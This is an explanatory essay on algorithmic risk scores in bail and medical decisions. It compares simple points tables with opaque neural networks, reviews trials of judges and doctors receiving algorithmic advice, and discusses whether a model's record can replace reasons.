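| Fact | Weight | Weight × 2.5 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 20 | 1.10 | 2.75 | 3 |
| Aged 21 to 30 | 0.75 | 1.88 | 2 |
| Aged 31 to 50 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Aged 51 or over | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One past failure to appear | 0.80 | 2.00 | 2 |
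| Two or more | 1.20 | 3.00 | 3 |

Suppose the court releases everyone with 3 points or fewer and sets bail for the rest. A man of 40 who has missed court once gets 1 point for his age and 2 for the missed date, so he is released. Among released defendants with 3 points, 20% missed court. A man of 19 with the same record gets 3 points for his age, which brings his total to 5, so the court sets bail, and his lawyer can see at once that his age made the difference.

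### How much accuracy the short table loses

Jung and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the court had followed this table:

| Who decides | Released without bail | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 69% | 13.3% |
| Two-input table | 79% | 13.0% |

The court would have set bail for about a third fewer people. Complex models that used all 64 available facts did almost no better than the table. One of these was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

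The second row depends on estimated outcomes for people whom judges didn't release. To test those estimates, the researchers assumed a hidden trait that tripled a defendant's odds of release and either tripled the odds of missing court or cut them to a third. The estimated rate of missed dates typically moved by about one percentage point. An error of that size could turn the table's slightly lower rate of missed dates into a slightly higher one, but ten more people per hundred defendants would still be released.

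The table's advantage seems to come from giving the two facts sensible weights and from treating like cases alike, which doesn't require a model with hundreds of trees. Judges released young people with two or more missed dates about as often as older people with one. Some judges released more than 90% of defendants, while others released only about half. This explanation fits the finding from New York that a model of the judges' own habits achieved about half of the possible gain.

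Rudin writes that rounding the weights of a logistic regression, as this method does, doesn't tend to give accurate models. She prefers programs that search directly for the best whole-number points. Jung and colleagues compared the two approaches on 21 public datasets, covering subjects from credit approval to poisonous mushrooms. Both made correct predictions 86% of the time on average. The direct search had up to six hours for each model and finished on only seven of the datasets, but even on those seven its results were nearly identical to those of rounding.

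Rounding does little damage because it mostly changes the order of people whose scores were already close. Jung and colleagues treat the simplification as random error added to the scores of a fuller model. If the scores follow a bell curve, then

simple AUC = Φ(Φ⁻¹(full AUC) ÷ √(1 + γ))

Here Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into the share of the curve to its left, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. γ is the variance of the added error divided by the variance of the full model's scores among people with the same outcome. γ averaged 0.22 for tables with five inputs. At that value, an AUC of 0.90 falls to about 0.88, and an AUC of 0.70 falls to about 0.68.

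But the full model in this calculation is itself a weighted sum, so the formula can't measure what a more flexible model would add. On the 21 datasets, random forests had an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for tables with up to five inputs. In one dataset, the task was to predict from the positions of three pieces whether White could win a chess endgame. All the weighted sums did badly on this task, presumably because the value of a square depends on where the other pieces are.

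Crime prediction seems closer to the bail example than to the chess one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. They suggest that flexible models gain most from data such as images, sound and text, whereas a typical risk tool has only a few inputs, such as age, criminal history, pending charges and employment. So courts have probably lost little by mostly keeping the older kind of score. Rudin and her co-authors go further, writing in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* that nobody has shown opaque models to be better than readable ones in criminal justice.

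### Where complexity pays

A model with more variables can do better on medical records. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's best model for predicting heart test results used far too many variables for a doctor to add up at the bedside. Each of those variables had a name, though, while nobody can put the pixels of an X-ray in a points table without first deciding what to look for.

In 2021, researchers used knee X-rays to study why Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than other patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same grade. The cause might lie outside the knee, for example in stress. Or the grading system, which doctors developed decades ago in White British populations, might not capture a cause inside the knee.

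The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays to predict patients' reported pain instead of the radiologists' grade, then tested it on 1,295 other patients. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it to 6.1. Much of the unexplained pain therefore seemed to have a cause visible in the X-ray. The network explained only 16% of the overall variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade.

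The researchers couldn't say what the network had found. The features that radiologists commonly record accounted for 73% of the variation in its scores, and the source of the rest remained unidentified. A heat map showed which parts of the image most influenced its scores, but not what was wrong with them.

Later work with the same collection of X-rays gives a reason for caution. Dartmouth Health describes models that "predicted" from knee X-rays, with surprising accuracy, whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which the images don't show. The models relied on unintended patterns in the data. Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) that people want to assume a model sees what a human with better eyesight would see.

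Such shortcuts are common in medical imaging. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists several, including models that detected a collapsed lung from the chest drain used to treat it. Rudin mentions a network that relied on the word "portable" printed on X-rays, which identified the type of machine. A doctor would spot either mistake immediately in a written rule. The 2021 researchers looked for shortcuts and found that their network still predicted pain among patients of the same race or income level and didn't seem to depend on where the X-ray was taken. These checks make a shortcut less likely, but they can't rule out shortcuts that nobody thought to test for.

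### A warning sign in the heartbeat

Sudden cardiac death kills about 300,000 people a year in the United States, according to Scientific American. An implanted defibrillator can stop many of the abnormal heart rhythms that cause these deaths. To decide who needs one, doctors mostly rely on the ejection fraction, an ultrasound measure of the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that each beat pushes out. Most people who die this way never had their ejection fraction measured.

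Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, trained a neural network on 262,554 ECGs from a Swedish region, linked to death certificates. They kept the records of another 40% of patients sealed until a journal had provisionally accepted the paper. In those records, the network predicted sudden cardiac death within a year with an AUC of 0.872, compared with 0.697 for a standard heart risk score.

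| Group | Share of ECGs | Sudden cardiac death within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Low ejection fraction | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| High risk according to the network | 2.2% | 7.0% |

Only 13.9% of the network's high-risk group were known to have a low ejection fraction, so it mostly flagged people whom the usual measure had missed.

The evidence against a shortcut is also better here than in the knee study. Without retraining, the network predicted dangerous heart rhythms in a US health system with an AUC of 0.822. In a Taiwanese hospital, it predicted cardiac arrests caused by an abnormal rhythm with an AUC of 0.767, but arrests with other causes, such as lung failure, with an AUC of only 0.582. A network that had merely learned to recognize very sick people should have done well on both kinds of arrest.

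Software can also reduce an ECG to a list of standard measurements before a model uses it. *Performance of the 12-lead ECG in predicting short- and long-term risk* reports an AUC of only 0.68 for boosted trees that used such measurements. The difference suggests that the standard measurements leave out much of the useful information. The comparison is imperfect, though, because all of those patients already had a high risk of heart trouble, which makes them harder to tell apart.

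High-risk patients in Sweden who had a defibrillator were 54.4% less likely to suffer sudden cardiac death than Obermeyer and colleagues would have expected. Doctors chose who got the device, so the result is only suggestive, and the researchers call for a randomized trial.

### Naming what the network found

To find out what the network was responding to, Obermeyer and colleagues used a second model to gradually alter a real low-risk ECG so that its predicted risk rose, much as the mug shot study did with faces. Some of the changes were familiar to cardiologists, such as left axis deviation, a shift in the overall direction of the heart's electrical signal. Another was new, as far as the researchers know. In one of the ECG's 12 views of the heart, the sharp dip that normally ends the main spike became a slurred slope.

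They then measured this shape without the network, by calculating how abruptly the line changes between the top of the spike and its end. Patients with smoother endings were more likely to die suddenly in Sweden and to have dangerous heart rhythms in the United States, even after adjusting for the usual ECG measurements. The estimates for Taiwan were similar but too imprecise to be conclusive.

A measurement like this could go into a points table, which partly supports Rudin's answer about hidden patterns. But researchers needed the opaque model to find the pattern, and Rudin accepts that opaque models can be useful for discovery. The slurred slope also probably accounts for only part of the network's accuracy. It predicted death about as strongly as left axis deviation, a previously known ECG sign, and no previously known sign had been good enough to compete with the ejection fraction. A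 hospital that looked only for the slurred slope would probably miss many of the patients whom the full network flags.

The cause of the shape is even less certain. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest fibrosis, in which scar tissue between heart cells blocks and scatters the electrical signal. Among the few patients who had heart MRI scans, those in the riskiest tenth more often showed faint, widespread signs of scarring. The researchers call this explanation speculative. MRI often misses such scarring, so confirming the idea would require heart tissue samples from patients.

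## What happens when judges and doctors get the algorithm's advice

A model rarely makes the final decision. A judge or doctor combines its advice with everything else they know and can override it, but the simulated gains in bail and prescribing mostly assume that someone follows every recommendation. Person and algorithm together could do better than either would alone, or worse than both. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 studies that compared people alone, the algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help, and people with help did best in only 16.

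### Judges who override a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies how often judges override a risk-scoring tool's recommendations in a large mid-Atlantic city that has given judges risk scores since the mid-2000s. The journal version, published in 2025, has the same main results. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from 2016 to 2020. The city's tool is a points table that recommends jail for the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest score for new arrests. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to jail.

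A judge might override the tool simply because the judge is more lenient or stricter overall. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they estimate how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or had a new arrest if released. For defendants who were detained, they extrapolate from judges who released nearly everyone below a given score. A judge who differs from the tool only in leniency would get the same results as the tool at that release rate, so a judge who does worse must be ranking defendants less accurately by risk.

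On average, the judges' misconduct rate (missed court dates or new arrests among released defendants) was 2.4 percentage points higher than the tool's would have been, or about 15% of the average rate. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool would have done alone, even though they had all seen its advice.

The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. This estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, and the researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7% if the court had released everyone. If so, the people in jail would have had a lower misconduct rate, on average, than the people who went free. But the gap between the two rates is only slightly larger than the standard error of the 14.7% estimate.

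The 90% figure is more robust, although it depends on cases being assigned to judges almost at random. If the researchers ignored how cases were assigned and assumed nothing about the missing outcomes, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. When they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge at each score and used bounds for everyone else, it was still at least 87%. The results were similar when they counted only arrests for violence, so a special concern with violence probably doesn't explain the judges' choices.

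### What the better judges do differently

About 10% of judges did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as the other judges and weren't more experienced. A past job in law enforcement was the only background fact that helped predict a judge's performance. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The better and weaker judges used the recorded facts in almost the same way. To find out what else differed, Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's usual decisions, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as judges in New York had. The better judges did better than their model, so they seem to have had useful private information.

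In this city the researchers could see much of that information because they had the written reports that judges use. Judges generally decide from these reports before a video hearing that lasts less than five minutes. Weaker judges were harsher than better ones toward defendants with no phone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more lenient toward defendants whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim or witness, even though these factors did predict misconduct.

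Weaker judges also reacted more to alarming cases. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

Better judges set cash bail less often and made more use of supervision, addiction treatment and orders to stay away from victims. Angelova and colleagues see this as a sign that these judges understood defendants' needs. If supervision or treatment keeps people out of trouble, the judges may have succeeded partly by choosing more effective conditions, not only by predicting better.

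The comparison between the groups is approximate because the "better" group includes every judge with more than a 10% estimated chance of outperforming the tool, and some of those judges probably don't outperform it.

### Two randomized trials of the PSA

Studies of overrides compare judges who have advice with an algorithm acting alone. To find out whether the advice itself helps, researchers have to withhold it in some cases. In trials in Dane County, Wisconsin, and four Utah counties, they randomly chose the cases in which the judge received the PSA's scores and recommendation. The Wisconsin analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues covers 1,891 cases, and the Utah one by Imai and colleagues covers 9,855.

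| Share of all cases | Wisconsin, without PSA | Wisconsin, with PSA | Utah, without PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA agree | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge sets cash bail, PSA recommends release | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge releases, PSA recommends something stricter | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

In Wisconsin, the judge agreed with the PSA about 70% of the time without seeing it. A high rate of agreement is therefore poor evidence that a judge is following advice. Seeing the PSA raised agreement by about 6 percentage points in both places.

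The extra agreement in Wisconsin didn't measurably improve the decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as an error if the judge releases someone who then misses court or is arrested again, or sets cash bail for someone who would have come to court and not been arrested again. The judge's error rate didn't change significantly for missed court dates, new arrests or violent arrests. The PSA led the judge to set cash bail in some cases and drop it in others, but the overall share of cases with cash bail stayed at about 25%. These are interim results, but the estimates are fairly precise.

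An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect. But it found hints that the PSA made the judge more lenient toward women, regardless of their risk, and stricter toward high-risk men.

Following the PSA automatically would probably have made things worse in Wisconsin, because it recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases. For court attendance, the judge's own decisions were better if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. For violent arrests, they were better if an unnecessary bail order is at least 0.35 times as bad as such an arrest. At lower ratios the data can't show which was better, and the PSA alone was never clearly better than the judge.

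This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that a similar points table outperformed 90% of judges, because the two studies test different things. Angelova and colleagues compare the tool and the judge at the same release rate, which tests how well each ranks people. Ben-Michael and colleagues test the recommendations as the county wrote them, with a stricter cutoff than the judge's. Those recommendations can be too harsh even if the underlying scores rank people well.

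Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, a 2024 language model, on the same facts the PSA uses. It too was harsher than the judge and would have set unnecessary bail more often. This is weak evidence about current models, especially since Llama 3 had only a dozen facts about each person.

Utah's judges were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. When it recommended release, they set cash bail about 80% of the time if they hadn't seen the recommendation and 72% of the time if they had. The PSA did help predict rearrest. Among people whom judges released without seeing its recommendation, police rearrested 9.8% within two years if it would have recommended release, compared with 17.4% if it would have recommended something stricter. But whether the shift toward leniency was an improvement depends on how harmful cash bail is and what it prevents, which a risk score doesn't measure.

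### Scoring what the decision would change

Imai and colleagues propose replacing risk scores with "triage scores", which would estimate what happens under each possible decision. They sort defendants into four types according to whether they would be rearrested after release and after a cash bail order. Here are two invented groups of 100 defendants:

| Type | Rearrest if released? | Rearrest if given cash bail? | Group A | Group B |
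|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 55 | 50 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 30 | 5 |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 5 | 10 |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | 10 | 35 |

If the court releases everyone, 40 of the 100 people in each group are rearrested, so a perfectly accurate risk score gives both groups 40%. Cash bail reduces the number to 15 in group A but raises it to 45 in group B, perhaps because people who can't pay lose their jobs while in jail. Suppose the court considers a bail order one-fifth as bad as a rearrest. Cash bail for everyone in group A then does as much harm as 20 rearrests but prevents 25, so it is worthwhile. In group B, it does the same harm and causes 5 more rearrests.

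The court might also consider bail especially bad when the defendant would have stayed out of trouble without it. Imai and colleagues treat this as "regret", an extra loss that depends on what would have happened under the other decision.

Nobody can tell which type a particular defendant is, because the court makes only one decision in each case. Imai and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning separate values to what happened and what would have happened, then adding them. The total depends only on the rearrest rate under each decision, such as 40% and 15% for group A, and not on how many people in the group are of each type.

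Estimating even those two rates is hard because judges don't choose at random whom to release. Utah is an unusually good place to estimate them because the judges decided from files alone and the researchers obtained the same files. The researchers still have to assume that their statistical model captures everything in the arresting officers' statements that affected both the judge's decision and the outcome.

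When they applied this approach to the trial, the case for giving judges the PSA generally grew stronger the more harm they assumed cash bail does. That makes sense, because the PSA made Utah's judges more lenient. The study only shows how a court could evaluate decisions this way, and nobody has yet built a triage score for judges to use.

### When a recommendation changes who gets the blame

A recommendation goes beyond a risk score by proposing what the judge should do. Courts usually introduce the two together, which makes it hard to tell which one affects judges. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines an exception in Kentucky, where judges already had access to low, moderate and high risk levels. In June 2011 the state began recommending no money bail for people at low or moderate risk, without changing how it calculated the levels.

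Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% for these defendants, compared with high-risk ones. The new policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, so part of the increase could have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, Albright finds that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for people just below the high-risk cutoff.

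Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for misdemeanor defendants with no risk factors. These defendants were obviously low-risk, so judges could hardly have learned anything from the risk level.

Albright argues that a recommendation protects judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who ignored advice to detain takes all the blame, while a judge who followed a recommendation to release shares it with whoever designed the policy. The evidence fits this theory but doesn't rule out others. For example, judges may have treated the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted.

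Judges' behavior before elections also suggests that they worry about blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual habits soon afterwards, and misconduct among defendants changed little. Advice can therefore change decisions substantially without making them more accurate.

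Virginia's experience with sentencing was similar. The state gave judges risk scores for people convicted of certain nonviolent crimes, hoping to keep low-risk people out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2022), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the scores, but that incarceration and reoffending did not detectably fall. One reason was that judges often went easier on young defendants, whom the tool rated as high-risk largely because of their age. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since a sentencing judge may think that a 19-year-old deserves more mercy than a 40-year-old, even if the 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend.

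Kentucky's large response seems to be unusual. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithmic advice has so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that judges frequently ignore the recommendations, so the tools have done little to reduce money bail or detention. Judges may ignore the advice partly because of how it is presented. According to ideas42's *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment*, a better-designed report can lead judges to use the recommendations more.

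### Doctors who see a probability or a diagnosis

Doctors can respond strongly to an algorithm's estimate. In *Impact of a Machine Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support Tool on Antibiotic Prescribing* (2026), 224 emergency providers read eight scenarios about possible urinary tract infections. For each one, the researchers randomly chose whether to show a model's estimate of the chance that a lab test would find bacteria. The estimate significantly changed prescribing in four of the eight scenarios.

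The largest change was for a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood, whose urine test was moderately abnormal. Of the providers who didn't see the algorithm's estimate, 21.4% prescribed an antibiotic, compared with 68.5% of those who saw its estimate of an 82.7% chance of bacteria.

The patients were imaginary, so the study can't show whether these extra prescriptions would have helped. The objection to bail scores applies here too. A doctor who mistakes the 82.7% chance of finding bacteria for the chance that an antibiotic will help could prescribe antibiotics too often.

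Diagnostic software had a much smaller effect in the ALLIANCE trial, which gave 82 physicians at seven hospitals difficult rheumatology cases. Some used Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis, and the others used their normal search tools. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the results:

| | With Prof. Valmed | With normal search tools |
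|---|---|---|
| Correct before using the tools | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The software, Prof. Valmed, saved time but didn't make the doctors more accurate than an ordinary search did. ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease* reports that the software alone was also right 33.3% of the time, so it had no greater accuracy to offer a doctor who could search the literature.

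Medical students gained much more from a language model in another randomized trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*. The 68 students, about 34 in each group, worked through three cases. Those who could use ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual resources chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. The students with ChatGPT-4o also did better than the model alone, although three cases are too few to measure the model's accuracy well.

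The best evidence that algorithmic advice can help doctors comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a Swedish randomized trial with about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is the standard method. In the other, software sorted the mammograms by risk so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. The software also marked suspicious areas.

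Screening with the software detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard method, without raising more false alarms. In interim results, it had also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. A better measure of benefit is the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, many of which grow quickly. The software group had 12% fewer of these, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The trial shows that the software can save a lot of work without making screening worse, and that it probably improves detection.

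### When expert and algorithm do better together

An algorithm can help an expert only if it is right in some cases that the expert would get wrong. The expert must also know when to follow it, which is harder. Suppose an expert and an algorithm judge the same 100 cases. The expert is right in 90% of the 60 familiar cases but only 60% of the 40 unfamiliar ones, while the algorithm is right in 80% of each group. The expert alone would get 78 cases right and the algorithm alone 80, but an expert who followed the algorithm only in the unfamiliar cases would get 86 right.

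| Who decides | Correct in 60 familiar cases | Correct in 40 others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 54 | 24 | 78 |
| Algorithm alone | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Expert, who follows the algorithm in a random half of cases | 51 | 28 | 79 |
| Expert, who follows the algorithm only in the 40 others | 54 | 32 | 86 |

The advice is the same in the last two rows. If the expert follows it indiscriminately, the result is worse than letting the algorithm decide. The expert and the algorithm together do better than either alone only if the expert follows the advice in the right cases.

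McLaughlin and Spiess tested whether choosing more carefully when to give advice could achieve this. They asked people online to make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions each, and randomly varied which algorithm's advice they received. The designers of the most successful algorithm assumed that people would follow its advice only when unsure, so they concentrated on getting those cases right. People who used it outperformed both people without advice and the best algorithm alone. To build such an algorithm, a court or hospital would need data on outcomes and on where its own experts go wrong.

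The successful hospital trials used something like this selective approach. INSPIRE's prompts appeared only when a doctor had ordered a strong antibiotic for a patient who probably didn't need it. In the Swedish trial, the software directed the second radiologist's attention to the riskiest images. Showing radiologists a prediction may not be enough. Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment in which predictions didn't make radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

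The Wisconsin data also suggest giving advice selectively. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for the best rule for when to show judges the PSA. They found it was worth showing only for defendants with fairly high scores for both missed court dates and new arrests, plus a warning for violence. The rule reduced errors by only about one percentage point. Rambachan's New York analysis had similarly found that an algorithm was safest to use at the extremes of risk.

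A court could also let only some judges override the algorithm, to keep the contribution of the best tenth and avoid the mistakes of the rest. Past performance helps somewhat in choosing them. In the mid-Atlantic city, a judge whose misconduct rate relative to the tool was predicted, from the first half of the period, to be one percentage point worse was on average 0.69 points worse in the second half. But Angelova and colleagues caution that the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to reliably identify which ones outperform the tool.

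## Whether a good record can replace reasons

A hospital that can't explain why a neural network flagged a patient can still check how often the network has been right. Some philosophers think a good enough record justifies relying on a model, while others think courts and hospitals also owe people reasons. Trust is a willingness to rely on something, and it is warranted only if there is good evidence that relying on it will turn out well. Whether people do trust algorithms is a separate question, since they can trust a bad model or distrust a good one.

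### The case for relying on the record

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine often works without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for decades though its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors have also trusted explanations that were wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the plausible theory that this would keep the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. London thinks medicine usually lacks the causal knowledge that lets engineers explain why a bridge will stand, so choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain could harm patients for little benefit.

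The comparison with drugs is imperfect because trials of aspirin measure what happens to people who take it, whereas most tests of a model measure only how well it predicts. London accepts this, and wants models to be tested for their effect on patients and used only for the tasks on which they pass, much as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses. By that standard, the INSPIRE antibiotic prompts have a fairly good record. The New York bail model and the heart attack model have no such record yet, because nobody has tried them on real decisions.

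In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma argue that people can be justified in trusting an opaque model if it is reliable. For example, if a program that calculates chemotherapy doses gives trustworthy results most of the time, they argue, staff are justified in believing that the next dose is right. Evidence of reliability can come from comparing the program's results with known answers, checking that they don't depend on arbitrary modeling choices, reviewing past successes and failures, and asking experts. They doubt that an after-the-fact explanation could justify trust on its own, because it comes from another program that people would also need grounds to trust.

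A program that is right for 99% of patients could still be wrong for everyone with a rare kidney disease.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that a justified belief is not enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, to be safe. Another waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the algorithm's estimate, but each still needs a reason for choosing to treat or to wait.

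### A false entry in a defendant's file

Suppose a bail model gives each of 1,000 defendants a 40% risk of missing court, and 400 of them would miss it if released. The model is perfectly calibrated at this score. But the files of 50 of these defendants wrongly include a missed court date from someone with a similar name, and only 6 of those 50 would miss court if released.

| | Defendants | Would miss court | Actual rate | Score |
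|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct file | 950 | 394 | 41.5% | 40% |
| False missed date on file | 50 | 6 | 12% | 40% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 40% |

The score is more than three times too high for the 50 people whose files are wrong, and testing the model won't reveal this unless someone already knows who they are. The model's good record therefore can't reassure a defendant that the court is right about his own case.

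With the Public Safety Assessment, a defendant could see that he got two points for a missed court date and tell his lawyer that he was never due in court that day. With boosted trees, he would see only the 40%. He could still correct the error without understanding the model if the court showed him every fact it used, fixed the false one and ran the model again. That might work with ten facts, but the heart attack model used 16,405. If he knew the reasons for the prediction, he would know which entries to check. He could also respond to an entry that is true but misleading, for example by showing that he missed court because he was in the hospital.

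Reasons can also help people notice that they are using a model in conditions where it hasn't been tested. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was accurate because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, so the network's record would look excellent. But if a hospital used the scores to decide who could go home, those patients would lose the care that had kept them alive.

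London answers that the network correctly predicted deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different task. That is right, but someone has to notice that the task is different, which is much easier when they can see that asthma lowers the score. Understanding the pattern also required doctors who knew about intensive care, so a readable model alone would not have been enough.

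### Why a patient may need reasons less

The Swedish ECG network might rate a woman as high-risk although her ejection fraction is normal. Her doctor can't fully explain the rating, but can order other tests and repeat the ECG in case an electrode was in the wrong place. The patient can refuse a defibrillator. She most needs to know whether people like her live longer with one, and a trial could show this even if no one can explain the network. Until someone runs that trial, the network's record is a good reason to do more tests but a weak reason to operate.

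A defendant has fewer protections than a patient, because no second test can show whether he would come back to court and he can't refuse the decision. The model's record is also less certain in bail, because outcomes are missing for defendants who were jailed. Steging and Zbiegień found that different assumptions about these defendants even changed which facts a model relied on. So a court has a stronger duty to give reasons for jailing someone than a doctor has to explain a risk estimate that a patient is free to ignore.

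The difference depends more on the decision than on the profession. A patient can't refuse a hospital algorithm's decision to leave them out of a program for extra care, and may need a reason as much as the defendant does.

Opaque advice can also weaken a patient's say over her own treatment. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that if AI systems become more accurate than doctors, doctors will have at least a presumptive duty to follow them, even though nobody can meaningfully understand how they work. A system might rank treatments by years of life gained when the patient cares more about avoiding pain. Durán and Jongsma reply that the problem in that case is a lack of choice. A doctor can discuss several treatments and their risks with the patient without being able to explain the algorithm.

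### Whether judges and doctors meet the same standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) suspect in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold algorithms to a double standard. People often don't know what drove their own decisions and make up plausible reasons afterwards. We usually accept a judge's short explanation without asking what happened in the judge's brain, so Zerilli and colleagues think a similar explanation from an algorithm should be enough.

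There is good evidence that experts' stated reasons can be wrong. In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (1995), Evans, Harries and colleagues asked English doctors how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug to each of 130 imaginary patients. The researchers used regression to estimate how much each of 13 facts had affected each doctor's answers, then asked the doctors which facts they had used.

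| Fact about the patient | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Doctors for whom it measurably did (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Signs of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |

With only 130 cases per doctor, the analysis could have missed small effects. But many doctors evidently gave some facts much less weight than they believed. Their claims to have ignored a fact were more reliable, since those facts usually had little effect.

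Bail decisions have a similar problem. *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (Dhami, 2003) found that a simple rule predicted bail decisions in two courts better than a model based on the principles of due process. The judges relied on what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided, and those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. JUSTICE's *Remand Decision Making in the Magistrates Court* (2023), which covers 742 hearings in England, found that decision makers rarely gave reasons, although the law requires them.

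The best reply to Zerilli and colleagues is that other people can question a judge and hold the judge to the answer. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that people who give a reason tend to make later decisions that fit it, partly because others will criticize them if they don't. In one experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and researchers secretly handed them the photo they had rejected. Most didn't notice, and explained why they had chosen it. When they chose again later, they tended to pick the face they had defended, acting in line with reasons that were false when they gave them.

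Explaining a model's prediction after the fact does not change how the model makes its next one. Peters imagines an explanation that attributes a prediction of reoffending to age when the model used ethnicity. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer fixes it, whereas a judge who cites age has some motive to rely on age in the next case.

This argument applies only to opaque models, because a points table follows its stated reasons in every case, which no judge can do. A judge's future consistency also doesn't help the person who goes to jail today, unless his lawyer can use the stated reason to change the judge's mind or appeal. Peters knows of no study that compares how well human and algorithmic explanations predict later decisions. Magistrates in Harris County decided similar cases the same way only about three-quarters of the time, so any self-discipline among them was far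 from complete.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, gives another reason to hold algorithms to a stricter standard. Hill argues that human minds are opaque in fairly stable ways that are similar from person to person, whereas opaque models vary widely and can fail in ways nobody has seen before. Hill may overstate how alike people are, since the Harris County magistrates responded to quite different facts. But people have at least some idea of which human mistakes to look for, and no radiologist would diagnose a disease from the word "portable" printed on an X-ray, as one neural network did.

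### Too little trust and too much

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported experiments in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the person. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion". The distrust was unwarranted, because the model was still the better forecaster.

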